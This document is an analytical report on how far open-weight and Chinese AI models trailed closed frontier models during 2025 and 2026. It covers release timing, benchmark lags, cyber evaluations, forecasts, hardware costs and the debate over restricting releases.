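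Google's staged release of Gemini 4 Carbon was much faster. Google announced the model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*) and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription that starts at $100 a month in the United States (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*).

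### When the weights appeared

Chinese developers have also begun to release their best models in two steps. Z.ai put the weights of GLM-5.2 online on launch day, 16 June 2026, but Moonshot first offered Kimi K3 through its own service on 16 July and promised the weights for 27 July. Moonshot released them on schedule, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, and seven hosting companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter. UK AISI and CAISI published their first cyber test results for the model on 23 July, four days before anyone outside Moonshot could download it.

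Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Axios reported that only selected security partners had access during that time. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced on 23 October that the model was available as a service immediately and that the weights would follow by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release the next day.

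| Model | First access for outsiders | Wider access | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, then Fable 5 | 7 April, selected partners | 9 June, public service | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June, weights | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July, Moonshot's service | 27 July, weights | 11 |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, selected partners | about 28 August, weights (planned) | 14 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October, Moonshot's service | 4 November, weights | 12 |
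| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October, selected defenders | 10 November, public service | 13 |

When the lag is short, a delay of less than two weeks between opening a service and publishing the weights matters. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. The lag was 52 days when its service opened, almost a fifth shorter.

The choice of release date can also change an average. On Epoch AI's September scores, the open-weight lag for June to August 2026 averaged 6.1 months if Kimi K3 counts as open from 16 July. If it counts only from 27 July, older models remain the best open ones for another 11 days, with a lag of about eight months, and the three-month average rises to 6.5 months.

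### Chinese models that nobody can download

For those 11 days in July, Kimi K3 was in practice a closed Chinese model. On 26 July, the Chinese lag on Epoch's scores was 4.7 months, because Kimi K3 had passed every American model released before GPT-5.4 Pro. The open-weight lag was 8.2 months. If Moonshot had not released the weights as promised, the two lags would have continued to differ until someone released an open model as good as Kimi K3.

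Alibaba's Qwen4-Max raises the same issue, with no date set for resolving it. Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026) that Alibaba launched the model in mid-November without releasing the weights, and claimed that it rivals Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. If independent tests confirm that claim, Qwen4-Max will shorten the Chinese lag but not the open-weight lag, because nobody outside Alibaba can download it.

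Interconnects reports that Alibaba has usually kept its largest models closed, and it saw the company's July announcement of an open 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen 3.8 as a major change. Qwen4-Max shows that the change didn't extend to every flagship. Interconnects also argues that most Chinese developers published weights for practical reasons, to win users, attention and feedback. Developers with plenty of paying customers have less reason to do so, so the difference between the Chinese and open-weight lags could grow.

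Chinese developers also have unreleased models. In July, Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* cited a Reuters report that MiniMax was working on a 2.7-trillion-parameter model for release as early as that quarter. Size is weak evidence of how good a model in development is, and a model planned for launch within months is different from a finished one that a company withholds.

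Moonshot removed hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data before publishing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The company said this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, so on this one skill Moonshot could do better than the model it released. Tests of the public weights can't detect ability that a developer, Chinese or American, has left out of the released model.

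### GLM-5.3 and Mythos on eight pairs of dates

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview make a useful example because Anthropic found them close in exploit tests and both were released in stages. The table treats them as equally capable and varies only the dates. The mid-February date in the first row is SemiAnalysis's assumption about when Mythos finished training, not a date from Anthropic.

| Start of the count | Lag in months to GLM-5.3's announcement, 14 August | Lag in months to the planned release of its weights, 28 August |
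|---|---|---|
| Mythos finishes training, about 15 February | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Anthropic's staff start using it, 24 February | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Selected partners get it, 7 April | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| The public gets Fable 5, 9 June | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The estimates range from 2.2 to 6.4 months, mostly because of the choice of starting date. Counting from Anthropic's internal use instead of its public release adds three and a half months, while counting to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights adds only half a month.

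Some of these pairs of dates are poor comparisons. Counting from Anthropic's internal use to Z.ai's publication of weights includes all of both companies' testing time in the lag. Counting from Fable 5's public release to GLM-5.3's announcement leaves out both companies' testing time. The 4.2-month figure is more consistent because it measures the time between the dates when each developer released its model to selected partners.

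For cyber defense, 4.7 months is the more useful figure. It is how long selected defenders had Mythos Preview before attackers could download GLM-5.3. Counting from 9 June would be misleading because Fable 5's filters were designed to block the relevant cyber skills.

A company choosing a programming assistant might reasonably measure the lag from 9 June, but it would need to compare a different pair of models, because the exploit tests don't show that GLM-5.3 matched Fable 5 at ordinary software work.

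### Hidden leads and slow testing

Epoch AI warns that unreleased models make its estimate too low, and the size of that error depends on how long each side waits:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If both developers release their models three months after training, the gap between release dates correctly measures how far the follower trails in being able to build a comparable model. If the leader waits 114 days, as SemiAnalysis assumes for Mythos and Fable, and the follower waits one month, that gap is 2.8 months too short.

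Safety testing is one reason leaders wait longer to release models. Followers that skip some of it will appear to catch up faster than their research alone would allow. This effect enters the formula in the same place as a hidden lead and pushes the estimate in the same direction, though it is sometimes treated as a separate objection to published lags.

SemiAnalysis considered whether release delays could explain why open models caught up so quickly in the agent period. It replied that long delays are not new: GPT-4's was 218 days, and the delay from Mythos to Fable was at most about half that. This is a reasonable reply about the trend. If leading labs now wait less before release, the older lags need a larger correction, and the lag would have fallen even more steeply since then.

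The reply doesn't address the size of the current lag. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. If Opus 4.5 had also been released 114 days after it was trained, and Kimi K2.6 had been released as soon as it was trained, the gap between the finished models would have been about eight and a half months.

That is an upper-end illustration, because SemiAnalysis gives no delay for either model. Its two examples, GPT-4 and Mythos, aren't the closed models it used to measure catch-up times. The 114 days also span two products. Fable 5 was an upgrade that cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic presumably spent part of that time improving the model rather than testing it.

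The date a model finished training is imprecise. Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more *post-training*, the later stage that teaches a model to carry out tasks, so most of the model existed before July. Anthropic's staff received an early version of Mythos in February. It may have been weaker than the version the company tested for its April report, so counting from 24 February could overstate the lag.

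A hidden lead also matters less when another company has already released a model that beats the trailing one. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5.4 Pro was the first released model to beat Kimi K3, and it came out 4.4 months before Moonshot opened its service. Anthropic's staff had begun using Mythos Preview only nine days before GPT-5.4 Pro's release. Even if that early version was already better than Kimi K3, counting from its first internal use would raise the lag only to 4.7 months. OpenAI's staff presumably also had GPT-5.4 Pro for some time before its release, which would add more to the lag.

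The larger obstacle is that neither Moonshot nor Z.ai has said when it first used Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 internally, so there is no date to compare with Anthropic's 24 February. The lag between public release dates is probably too short, but adding the leader's delay between internal use and release without subtracting the follower's would make it too long.

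## Did the lag narrow or widen through 2025 and 2026?

The lag of open-weight models grew through 2025 and shrank in 2026, though not back to its low point of January 2025. If an open-weight model counts as catching up only when it scores strictly higher than the closed model, the ECI scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 give an average lag of 3.8 months from the release of DeepSeek-R1 to the end of June 2025, 6.0 months in the second half of 2025, and 7.0 months from January to May 2026. Epoch's revised scores from September give an average of 6.7 months for January to May 2026 and 6.1 months for June to August.

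Most published estimates can't show a trend by themselves, because the researchers measured the lag only once or changed their method between measurements. CAISI (2026), for example, estimated a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and later matched GLM-5.2 with a six-month-old American model, but it had replaced some of its tests in between. The table lists the main estimates chronologically, but the figures in its last column don't form a single series.

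| Period or model | Measured by | Followers | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | open-weight | ECI | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | Raschka | open-weight | Progress Index | 4.3 |
| Models of January to September 2025 | AISI | open-weight | cyber | 6 to 10 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | open-weight | ECI | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Chinese | nine benchmarks in five domains | 8 |
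| Spring 2026 | the study of 17 benchmarks | open-weight | public; private | 4 to 6; 8 to 10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, April and June 2026 | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | open-weight | Intelligence Index | 2.2 and 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Chinese | revised suite in four domains | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | AISI | open-weight | cyber | 4 to 7 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Raschka | open-weight | Progress Index | 3.1 |
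| September 2026 | Mozilla | open-weight | METR's time horizons | 4.4 |
| GLM-5.3, counted from October 2026 | Barry | open-weight | Cyber ECI | 6 to 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 4 November 2026 | Raschka | open-weight | Progress Index | 2.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | Raschka | open-weight | Progress Index | 3.1 |

AISI and Raschka each used a single method to measure the lag at different times, and both found it shorter in 2026 than in 2025. Neither gives separate figures for early and late 2025, so their findings can't confirm or contradict the increase in the lag measured on the ECI during that year.

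### DeepSeek-R1 and the low point

The lag on the ECI fell from four months to 1.1 months on 20 January 2025, when DeepSeek R1 replaced DeepSeek V3 as the best open-weight model. Only one closed model, OpenAI's o1, scored higher than R1, and it had been released 34 days earlier. None of the later open-weight records, up to Kimi K3, brought the lag below three months. In the study of 17 benchmarks, the lags were also shortest around R1's release.

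Other scales don't show a low point there. On the Progress Index, Raschka puts R1 130 days behind, a longer lag than Llama 3.1 405B had the previous summer. The count starts on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. R1's lag was therefore more than four months if o1-preview was at least as good as R1, but only about one month if o1-preview was slightly worse.

R1 did get close to the leaders unusually early in a new phase. On SemiAnalysis's rescaled composite of the tests it chose for the reasoning period, R1 trailed o1 by 12.1 points. At the start of the previous period, Llama 2 trailed GPT-3.5 Turbo by 35.8 points. Interconnects credits DeepSeek with switching to reasoning models faster than many American companies did. A follower that adopts a new method quickly can shorten the lag a great deal, but only until the leaders improve the method.

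SemiAnalysis also argues that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but R1 may have been further behind in practice than the firm's tests for that period suggested. Those tests included competition mathematics and expert exam questions, which don't measure whether a model can finish a long piece of work.

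### How open models fell back during 2025

DeepSeek's update to R1 in May 2025 set a new open-weight record on the ECI but still scored just below o1, so it didn't shorten the lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking passed o1 on 25 July. The open-weight record barely rose over the rest of the year, from 145.81 points to 146.46, which DeepSeek's V3.2 reached in December. Over the same months, the closed record rose from 148.13 to 154.19.

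CAISI's tests showed the same slowdown. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI found only a modest improvement over DeepSeek V3.1, which it had tested in September. Kimi K2 Thinking still trailed GPT-5 and Opus 4 on agentic cyber and software tasks.

The study of 17 benchmarks found that the lag grew on both its public and its private tests. Because the two groups have no benchmarks in common, growth in both is better evidence than growth in either alone, though the study says this doesn't prove that the trend is real. Some scores from 2023 and 2024 came from developers themselves, while most of the newer ones came from independent testers. This difference makes comparisons with the years before R1 less reliable, but has less effect on the growth measured after R1.

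Open-weight models also took longer to match closed records on the ECI. R1 matched one after 4.3 months, and Kimi K2.5 later matched two, after 7.6 and 9.4 months.

The American and Chinese trend lines also diverge on CAISI's May 2026 chart. But they are straight lines fitted to a few record-setting models, so the earlier records would have made them diverge even if Chinese models had started catching up that spring.

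Epoch AI's small rise from three months to four points the same way but adds little, because the two averages come from different procedures.

### The saw-tooth

The lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out, then drops by months. The table shows the five drops on the ECI since the start of 2025. The first four use the May 2026 scores, and the fifth, for Kimi K3, uses the September scores.

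| Open-weight release | Lag in months the day before | Lag in months on the day | Points behind the leader on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | 4.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, 25 July 2025 | 7.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K2.5, 27 January 2026 | 9.4 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Kimi K2.6, 20 April 2026 | 8.4 | 5.0 | 6.1 |
| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 | 7.9 | 4.4 | 5.2 |

The choice of dates can create a trend in either direction. From 27 January to 19 April 2026, the lag widened from 5.7 months to 8.4. Moving each date by one day, to 26 January and 20 April, turns this into a narrowing from 9.4 months to 5.0. It is fairer to compare high points with high points and low points with low points. The high points and the low points both rose until January 2026 and then fell.

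The lag on release day shortened by only 0.6 months from Kimi K2.6 to Kimi K3, a fall small enough to treat with caution. In Epoch's September table, Kimi K2.6's score is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way, or about 1.4 months at the usual 14 points of frontier progress a year. The closed models' scores add further uncertainty.

Small revisions can also move an open-weight model past a closed model's record, so a few benchmark results can change the estimated lag by one month. Epoch's choice of matching rule can change it by two months. The growth in the lag's high points, from 4.2 months to 9.4, is much harder to attribute to either cause.

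### AISI finds a shorter lag in 2026

AISI's cyber tests are the best evidence from a government institute that the lag narrowed, because AISI chose its 70 narrow tasks to allow comparisons with models it had tested earlier. On those tasks, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each trailed the leading models by less than six months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. The lag shrank even though the leading models had also improved quickly up to February 2026.

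The improvement is much less clear on AISI's simulated company network, because both models' lags were still within the old range. Open models had caught up on separate hacking skills, but the results don't show the same for carrying out a long attack.

The lag in cyber skills also doesn't seem to have tracked the lag in general ability. R1 came out in January 2025, so AISI's older range may include it. If so, R1 was at least six months behind in cyber skills when it came closest to the leaders in general ability.

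GLM-5.2 had little effect on the ECI lag either. The lag, counted from Gemini 3 Pro, kept growing through June and the first half of July. Kimi K3 then cut it from 7.9 months to 4.4.

In August, GLM-5.3 extended the progress to more advanced cyber skills. When it was announced, its lag was about the same as GLM-5.2's on the narrow tasks, but it had to improve much more to keep up because the leading models had improved sharply in April.

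The published figures make this hard to see. On 29 September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that Mythos Preview had come out five months earlier, although it had been nearly six. In mid-October, Barry put the lag at six to seven months. Someone reading these figures in order might think that GLM-5.3 was falling behind, when only the date to which the months were counted had changed.

### Reactions to Kimi K3

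Many commentators saw Kimi K3's release as a sudden change in the race. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* argued that it had caught up with the models that defined the American frontier "just weeks ago". Shen's (2026) *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* reported that analysts thought it could narrow the gap to weeks.

Axios relied mainly on Arena's rankings, which are based on users' votes. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, which is building what users see on a web page. In the broader text ranking, it beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had been Anthropic's flagship until Fable 5 came out 37 days earlier. So "weeks" is a fair description of that comparison.

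But Axios compared this result with CAISI's eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and suggested that America's lead had collapsed. The two figures come from different tests and different models, and neither the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index nor the ECI shows a drop from eight months to a few weeks. On the Artificial Analysis index, V4 Pro was only 2.2 months behind at release, and Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On the ECI, the best open-weight model of April was 5.0 months behind, and Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind.

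Nathan Lambert was more careful, writing in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. The lag on the ECI fell from 7.9 months to 4.4 on the day of release, which fits both of his ranges. But those ranges also fit the lag's usual rise and fall. Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K2.6 had each cut it by more than three months too, and it grew again after both.

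Lambert gave a reason to expect Kimi K3's gain to last longer than R1's. DeepSeek had been quick to adopt one new idea, while Moonshot had improved its data, model design, tools and training environments together. Moonshot says these changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2 at turning computing power into capability, though higher efficiency doesn't keep a company near the frontier if its rivals become more efficient too. Moonshot's release of the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro in October supports Lambert's view that Kimi K3 wasn't a one-off.

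Lambert still ranked two American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, above Kimi K3, and expected American companies to keep making the best ones. But Lambert thought the release raised the chance that China could take the lead outright. Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed and guessed that the lag was six months, with a minimum of four.

The sharpest disagreement came from two government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, which reported a week after the release that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the most recent leading models on cyberattack tasks. The Decoder reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2 percent on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent. Despite this 44-point gap, Kimi K3's cyber lag was only about three to five months, because the closed models of early 2026 had scored much lower than the most recent ones.

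Axios also expected the American companies to respond, and named GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 as models that could help them regain some of their lead. By autumn they had regained some of it as measured in points, but it was much less clear that they had done so in months.

### More points behind, but not more months

In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 points. Epoch AI noted that this was above the trend reasoning models had followed before GPT-6 Astra. Kimi K3 had scored 157 in September, so the best closed model now led it by about 17 points, compared with five in July. The real gap was presumably smaller, because Kimi K3.1 Pro is a stronger version of K3.

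The leaders seem to have sped up. GPT-5.5 Pro held the closed record in late April, with 161.7 points on the September scores. Fable 5.2 scored about 12 points more roughly six and a half months later, a rate of 22 points a year instead of 14. That rate is uncertain because it rests on only two records, and Epoch may have refitted the index between them. But even a smaller increase in the rate would widen the score gap if the lag in months stayed the same.

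If followers are always L months behind, they are at the level the leaders had L months ago. The score gap is then whatever the leaders have gained since:

score gap today = leaders' score today − leaders' score L months ago

A six-month lag equals a gap of seven points when the leading models improve by 14 points a year, and 11 points when they improve by 22. After the leading models speed up, the gap grows gradually for six months and then levels off, provided that the trailing models speed up as well.

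The table compares followers who repeat the leaders' acceleration six months later with followers who continue at 14 points a year:

| Months since the leaders sped up | Followers speed up too: points behind | Lag in months | Followers stay at 14 a year: points behind | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| 12 | 11 | 6 | 15 | 8.2 |

The two cases are identical for the first six months because the followers are still passing levels that the leaders reached before they sped up. The backward-looking lag therefore stays at six months, whether or not the followers will be able to match the faster pace. The score gap starts widening immediately, but it widens equally in both cases during those months.

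The number of days that one point on the Progress Index represents can vary. On 3 December, Amazon's Ergo had 323 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 and Fable 5.2 had 368. By Raschka's dates, the 14 points between Ergo and Kimi equal 84 days, or six days per point, because Fable 5 had reached Ergo's level in June and Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's in September. The 31 points between Kimi and Fable 5.2 equal 93 days, or three days per point. Part of the difference arises because the closed frontier advances in jumps, and a level counts as reached on the day a model passes it, no matter by how much.

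### The position in December 2026

On the Progress Index, the lag of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days on 3 December. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that the model had reached an American model's level within 93 days. It took 64 days, and the 93-day figure also includes the 29 days since Moonshot published the weights.

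By this index, the smallest lag in late 2026 was shorter than the lag when R1 came out. The lag on release day fell from 130 days for R1 to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The last drop, of about one month, could easily be noise, but the total drop of more than two months is less likely to be. That total depends on o1-preview ranking at least as high as R1. If R1 was slightly better, its lag was only 34 days, and the smallest lag was still in January 2025.

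The Intelligence Index measures the gap only in points. EconoTimes reported on 4 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by about 11 to 12 points, roughly the same as after the October revision. That similarity may mean the comparison didn't include Fable 5.2, so the gap to the best closed model could be larger.

Epoch AI, CAISI and AISI have not published a lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The estimate of about three months for December therefore relies on tests by Artificial Analysis, whose indexes showed shorter lags than the ECI for Kimi K3. If the ECI result for Kimi K3.1 Pro were similar to its result for Kimi K3, the December lag would be a month or two longer.

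## Does the past lag predict when today's leading capabilities will spread?

The published lags describe the past. A lag of three months in December 2026 doesn't mean that people will be able to download an open model as capable as that month's best closed model by March 2027. Anyone who wants to restrict a dangerous capability, or prepare for it, needs to know how long it will take to spread. AISI warns that its estimated lag of four to seven months in cyber skills doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

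Past records give a rough test of how well the backward-looking lag predicts the wait until an open-weight model beats a new record. For each record that a closed model set in 2025, starting with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the table compares the lag on the day of the record with the wait that followed. It uses the scores Epoch AI published in May 2026, except for the last two waits, which end with Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and use the September scores.

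| Closed record | Release | Backward-looking lag that day, in months | Actual wait in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 3.9 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 5.8 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 3.7 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 5.7 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 7.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | | 5.3 | 7.3 |

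The wait averaged two months longer than the lag on release day. The lag also predicted poorly which waits would be long, since the three shortest lags were followed by waits of 4.0, 8.4 and 9.4 months. The evidence is limited because the seven waits ended with only four open-weight releases.

Part of the two-month difference comes from the method. Suppose open-weight developers beat every closed record exactly six months after it was set. The backward-looking lag counts from the first closed model that still scores higher, and that model would always be less than six months old. So the backward-looking lag would underestimate how long open-weight developers will take to beat the latest record, even though the delay is constant.

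### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Dborin fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. The line reached zero around 3 December. Dborin's company, Doubleword, sells services for running open-weight models, so it benefits when customers expect those models to catch up. But Dborin joked about the forecast, telling readers to liquidate their pensions, and then showed that the average lag over 18 benchmarks wasn't shrinking.

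The forecast was wrong. On 3 December, Raschka found that the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on the Progress Index. On the Intelligence Index, which Dborin used, it trailed by 11 or 12 points. Amazon did release an open-weight model that week, Ergo, on 1 December, but it was 175 days behind.

The forecast would have looked better if Artificial Analysis hadn't changed its tests in October. Before then, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only three points below the best closed model. It still hadn't caught up, and Anthropic has since released a stronger model.

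The straight-line projection also required open models to improve faster than the leaders. The best open models were about three months behind in June, so to catch up by December they had to cover nine months of the leaders' progress in six. Much of the earlier narrowing had come from coding, where the lag had fallen from 15 months to one or two. On most other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. Because so little of the coding lag remained, coding couldn't keep reducing the overall lag at the same rate.

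SemiAnalysis's claim that the catch-up time halves in each period implies about 2.4 months for the next one, but nobody can check that until a new period begins. The firm's explanation of the pattern is more useful. At the start of a period, one lab pulls ahead with an advance, and the others then work out what it did and copy it. If so, how long others take to match today's best models depends on whether those models contain something the others haven't yet figured out, and we can't tell that from an average of past lags.

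### Have open models matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5?

The April models are a good test because they improved so much on earlier models. If open models stayed four to seven months behind the leading models, one would match Mythos Preview's cyber skills between August and November 2026. But Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If open models instead stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, one would match Mythos Preview seven months later, between March and June 2027.

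By October, the result depended on the test:

| Closed model | Test | Best open-weight result | Months since the closed model's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead | 6.4, ended 4 November |
| Fable 5, 9 June | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead | 4.9, ended 4 November |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Anthropic's exploit tests | GLM-5.3 close | 4.7, at the planned release of the weights |
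| GPT-5.5, 23 April | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 two points short | 5.8 and running on 16 October |
| Mythos Preview, 7 April | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 five points short | 6.3 and running on 16 October |

In general ability, open models seem to have caught up with the spring's closed models. The first two rows follow from Raschka's dates. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 exactly 95 days earlier, on 23 April. The first closed model at Kimi K3.1 Pro's level was Fable 5.1, in September, so Kimi K3.1 Pro must have passed everything released earlier. Someone who used the 95 days as a forecast in July would have been far off, because GPT-5.5 kept its lead over the open models Raschka lists for about twice that long.

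The cyber gap is harder to judge. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in September that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic had predicted in April that such skills would soon spread, so it was assessing its own forecast. Lambert (2026), who is much less worried about open models than Anthropic is, agreed in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold.

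Independent test results are less clear. GLM-5.3 still scored below both April models on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI in late October. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that it also trailed the leading models in Irregular's tests.

Epoch hasn't published a cyber score for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Moonshot deliberately weakened that model's hacking skills. If no open model has passed the April models on the Cyber ECI since October, then by 5 December Mythos Preview had led for eight months and GPT-5.5 for seven and a half. Both leads are longer than the lags of four to seven months AISI found for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but within the six to ten months it found for most of 2025.

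A correct forecast of when a capability will spread may not predict how much damage it will do. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos Preview. A month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. He argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have accelerated existing risks rather than created a new kind.

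A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people called "Black October". By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what was coming. The disclosures don't settle the dispute, because defenders looking for flaws to fix also produce them.

### From downloadable to runnable at home

Most people can't run the best open models on their own computers. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how long leading performance takes to reach consumer hardware. According to the copy of its findings on Longterm Wiki, a single gaming graphics card that cost less than $2,500, Nvidia's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the leading models of six to 12 months earlier. For models of up to 40 billion parameters, the size Epoch matched to this card, the lag was seven months.

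Those months cover the whole lag between the leading closed models and models that run on a home computer, so they already include the wait for an open model. That August, the best open model of any size was between three and four months behind on the ECI. Consumer hardware therefore added perhaps three months, though the two estimates come from different tests. Epoch cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to optimize them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

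Epoch hasn't updated the estimate, and the best open models have since become much larger. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many cards it would take just to hold the weights, compressed to four bits each:

| Model | Parameters | Weights at four bits | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit in Epoch's estimate | 40 billion | 20 GB | 1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | at least 5 |
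| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | about 375 GB | at least 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | at least 44 |

At $2,500 each, the cards for Kimi K3 would cost about $110,000, not counting the machines to put them in. The model needs additional memory for the text it is processing. A user could keep some of the weights in ordinary memory, but the model would run much more slowly.

GLM-5.3 is more worrying than Kimi K3 because it is the strongest open model in cyber skills and only about a ninth of the size, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The five cards needed to run it cost around $12,500, which a small criminal group could afford. Hardware therefore delays its spread less than Kimi K3's.

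People can also rent the hardware or pay a hosting company by the token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Like a closed developer, a hosting company can watch for misuse and close an account, but someone who rents bare machines runs a private copy without that oversight. The delay before a capability runs on consumer hardware is therefore a reasonable estimate of when hobbyists will have it at home, but a well-funded attacker could get it sooner.

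### Could restrictions stop the spread?

Published lags come from years in which developers were mostly free to release what they liked. *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, from The Next Web, reports that the White House's voluntary framework provides for cyber-risk reviews of some closed models but apparently doesn't cover open ones. Z.ai itself chose to delay GLM-5.3 by two weeks. Because little prevented followers from publishing, a short lag from this period can't show how fast they would catch up under stricter rules.

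Some people nevertheless see the short lag as a sign that nobody can stop the spread. In an article carried by TraeAI, Lambert called GLM-5.3 a step towards the "inevitable proliferation" of very strong cyber capabilities, and SemiAnalysis holds that nothing stays secret forever. Mythos Preview partly supports this view, because an open model came close to it in exploit tests within five months even though Anthropic let only selected partners use it. Withholding a model therefore gains a company some time but can't prevent others from building something similar.

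Clem Delangue, who runs the open-model platform Hugging Face, adds that the spread of capabilities helps defenders, because a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company did use GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack on itself.

Papadatos, of the AI safety organization SaferAI, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit. Papadatos argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't, so the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". By this argument, the short lag is a reason to restrict releases. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also warned about open models with advanced cyber skills three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, though OpenAI competes with such models.

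The case for restriction is stronger than the lag alone suggests, because only a few companies publish models near the frontier. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private and no other open model had scored higher than Ergo, the open-weight lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93. But one company's restraint would have added only those nearly three months, which is little delay, because the next publisher was not far behind.

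A restriction would have to cover every developer capable of reaching the dangerous level, because even one release is irreversible. The lag of the best open model doesn't measure how many other developers are close behind, and that number matters as much as the lag to a government considering an international agreement.

The United States has tried to keep the most advanced chips from China, which is a partial exception to the lack of restrictions. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier with roughly a seventh as much computing power. Chip limits may hardly matter, or the lag might be much shorter without them, but nobody has measured what it would have been with free access to chips. Unlike limits on release, chip limits slow a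 developer down without preventing it from publishing what it builds.

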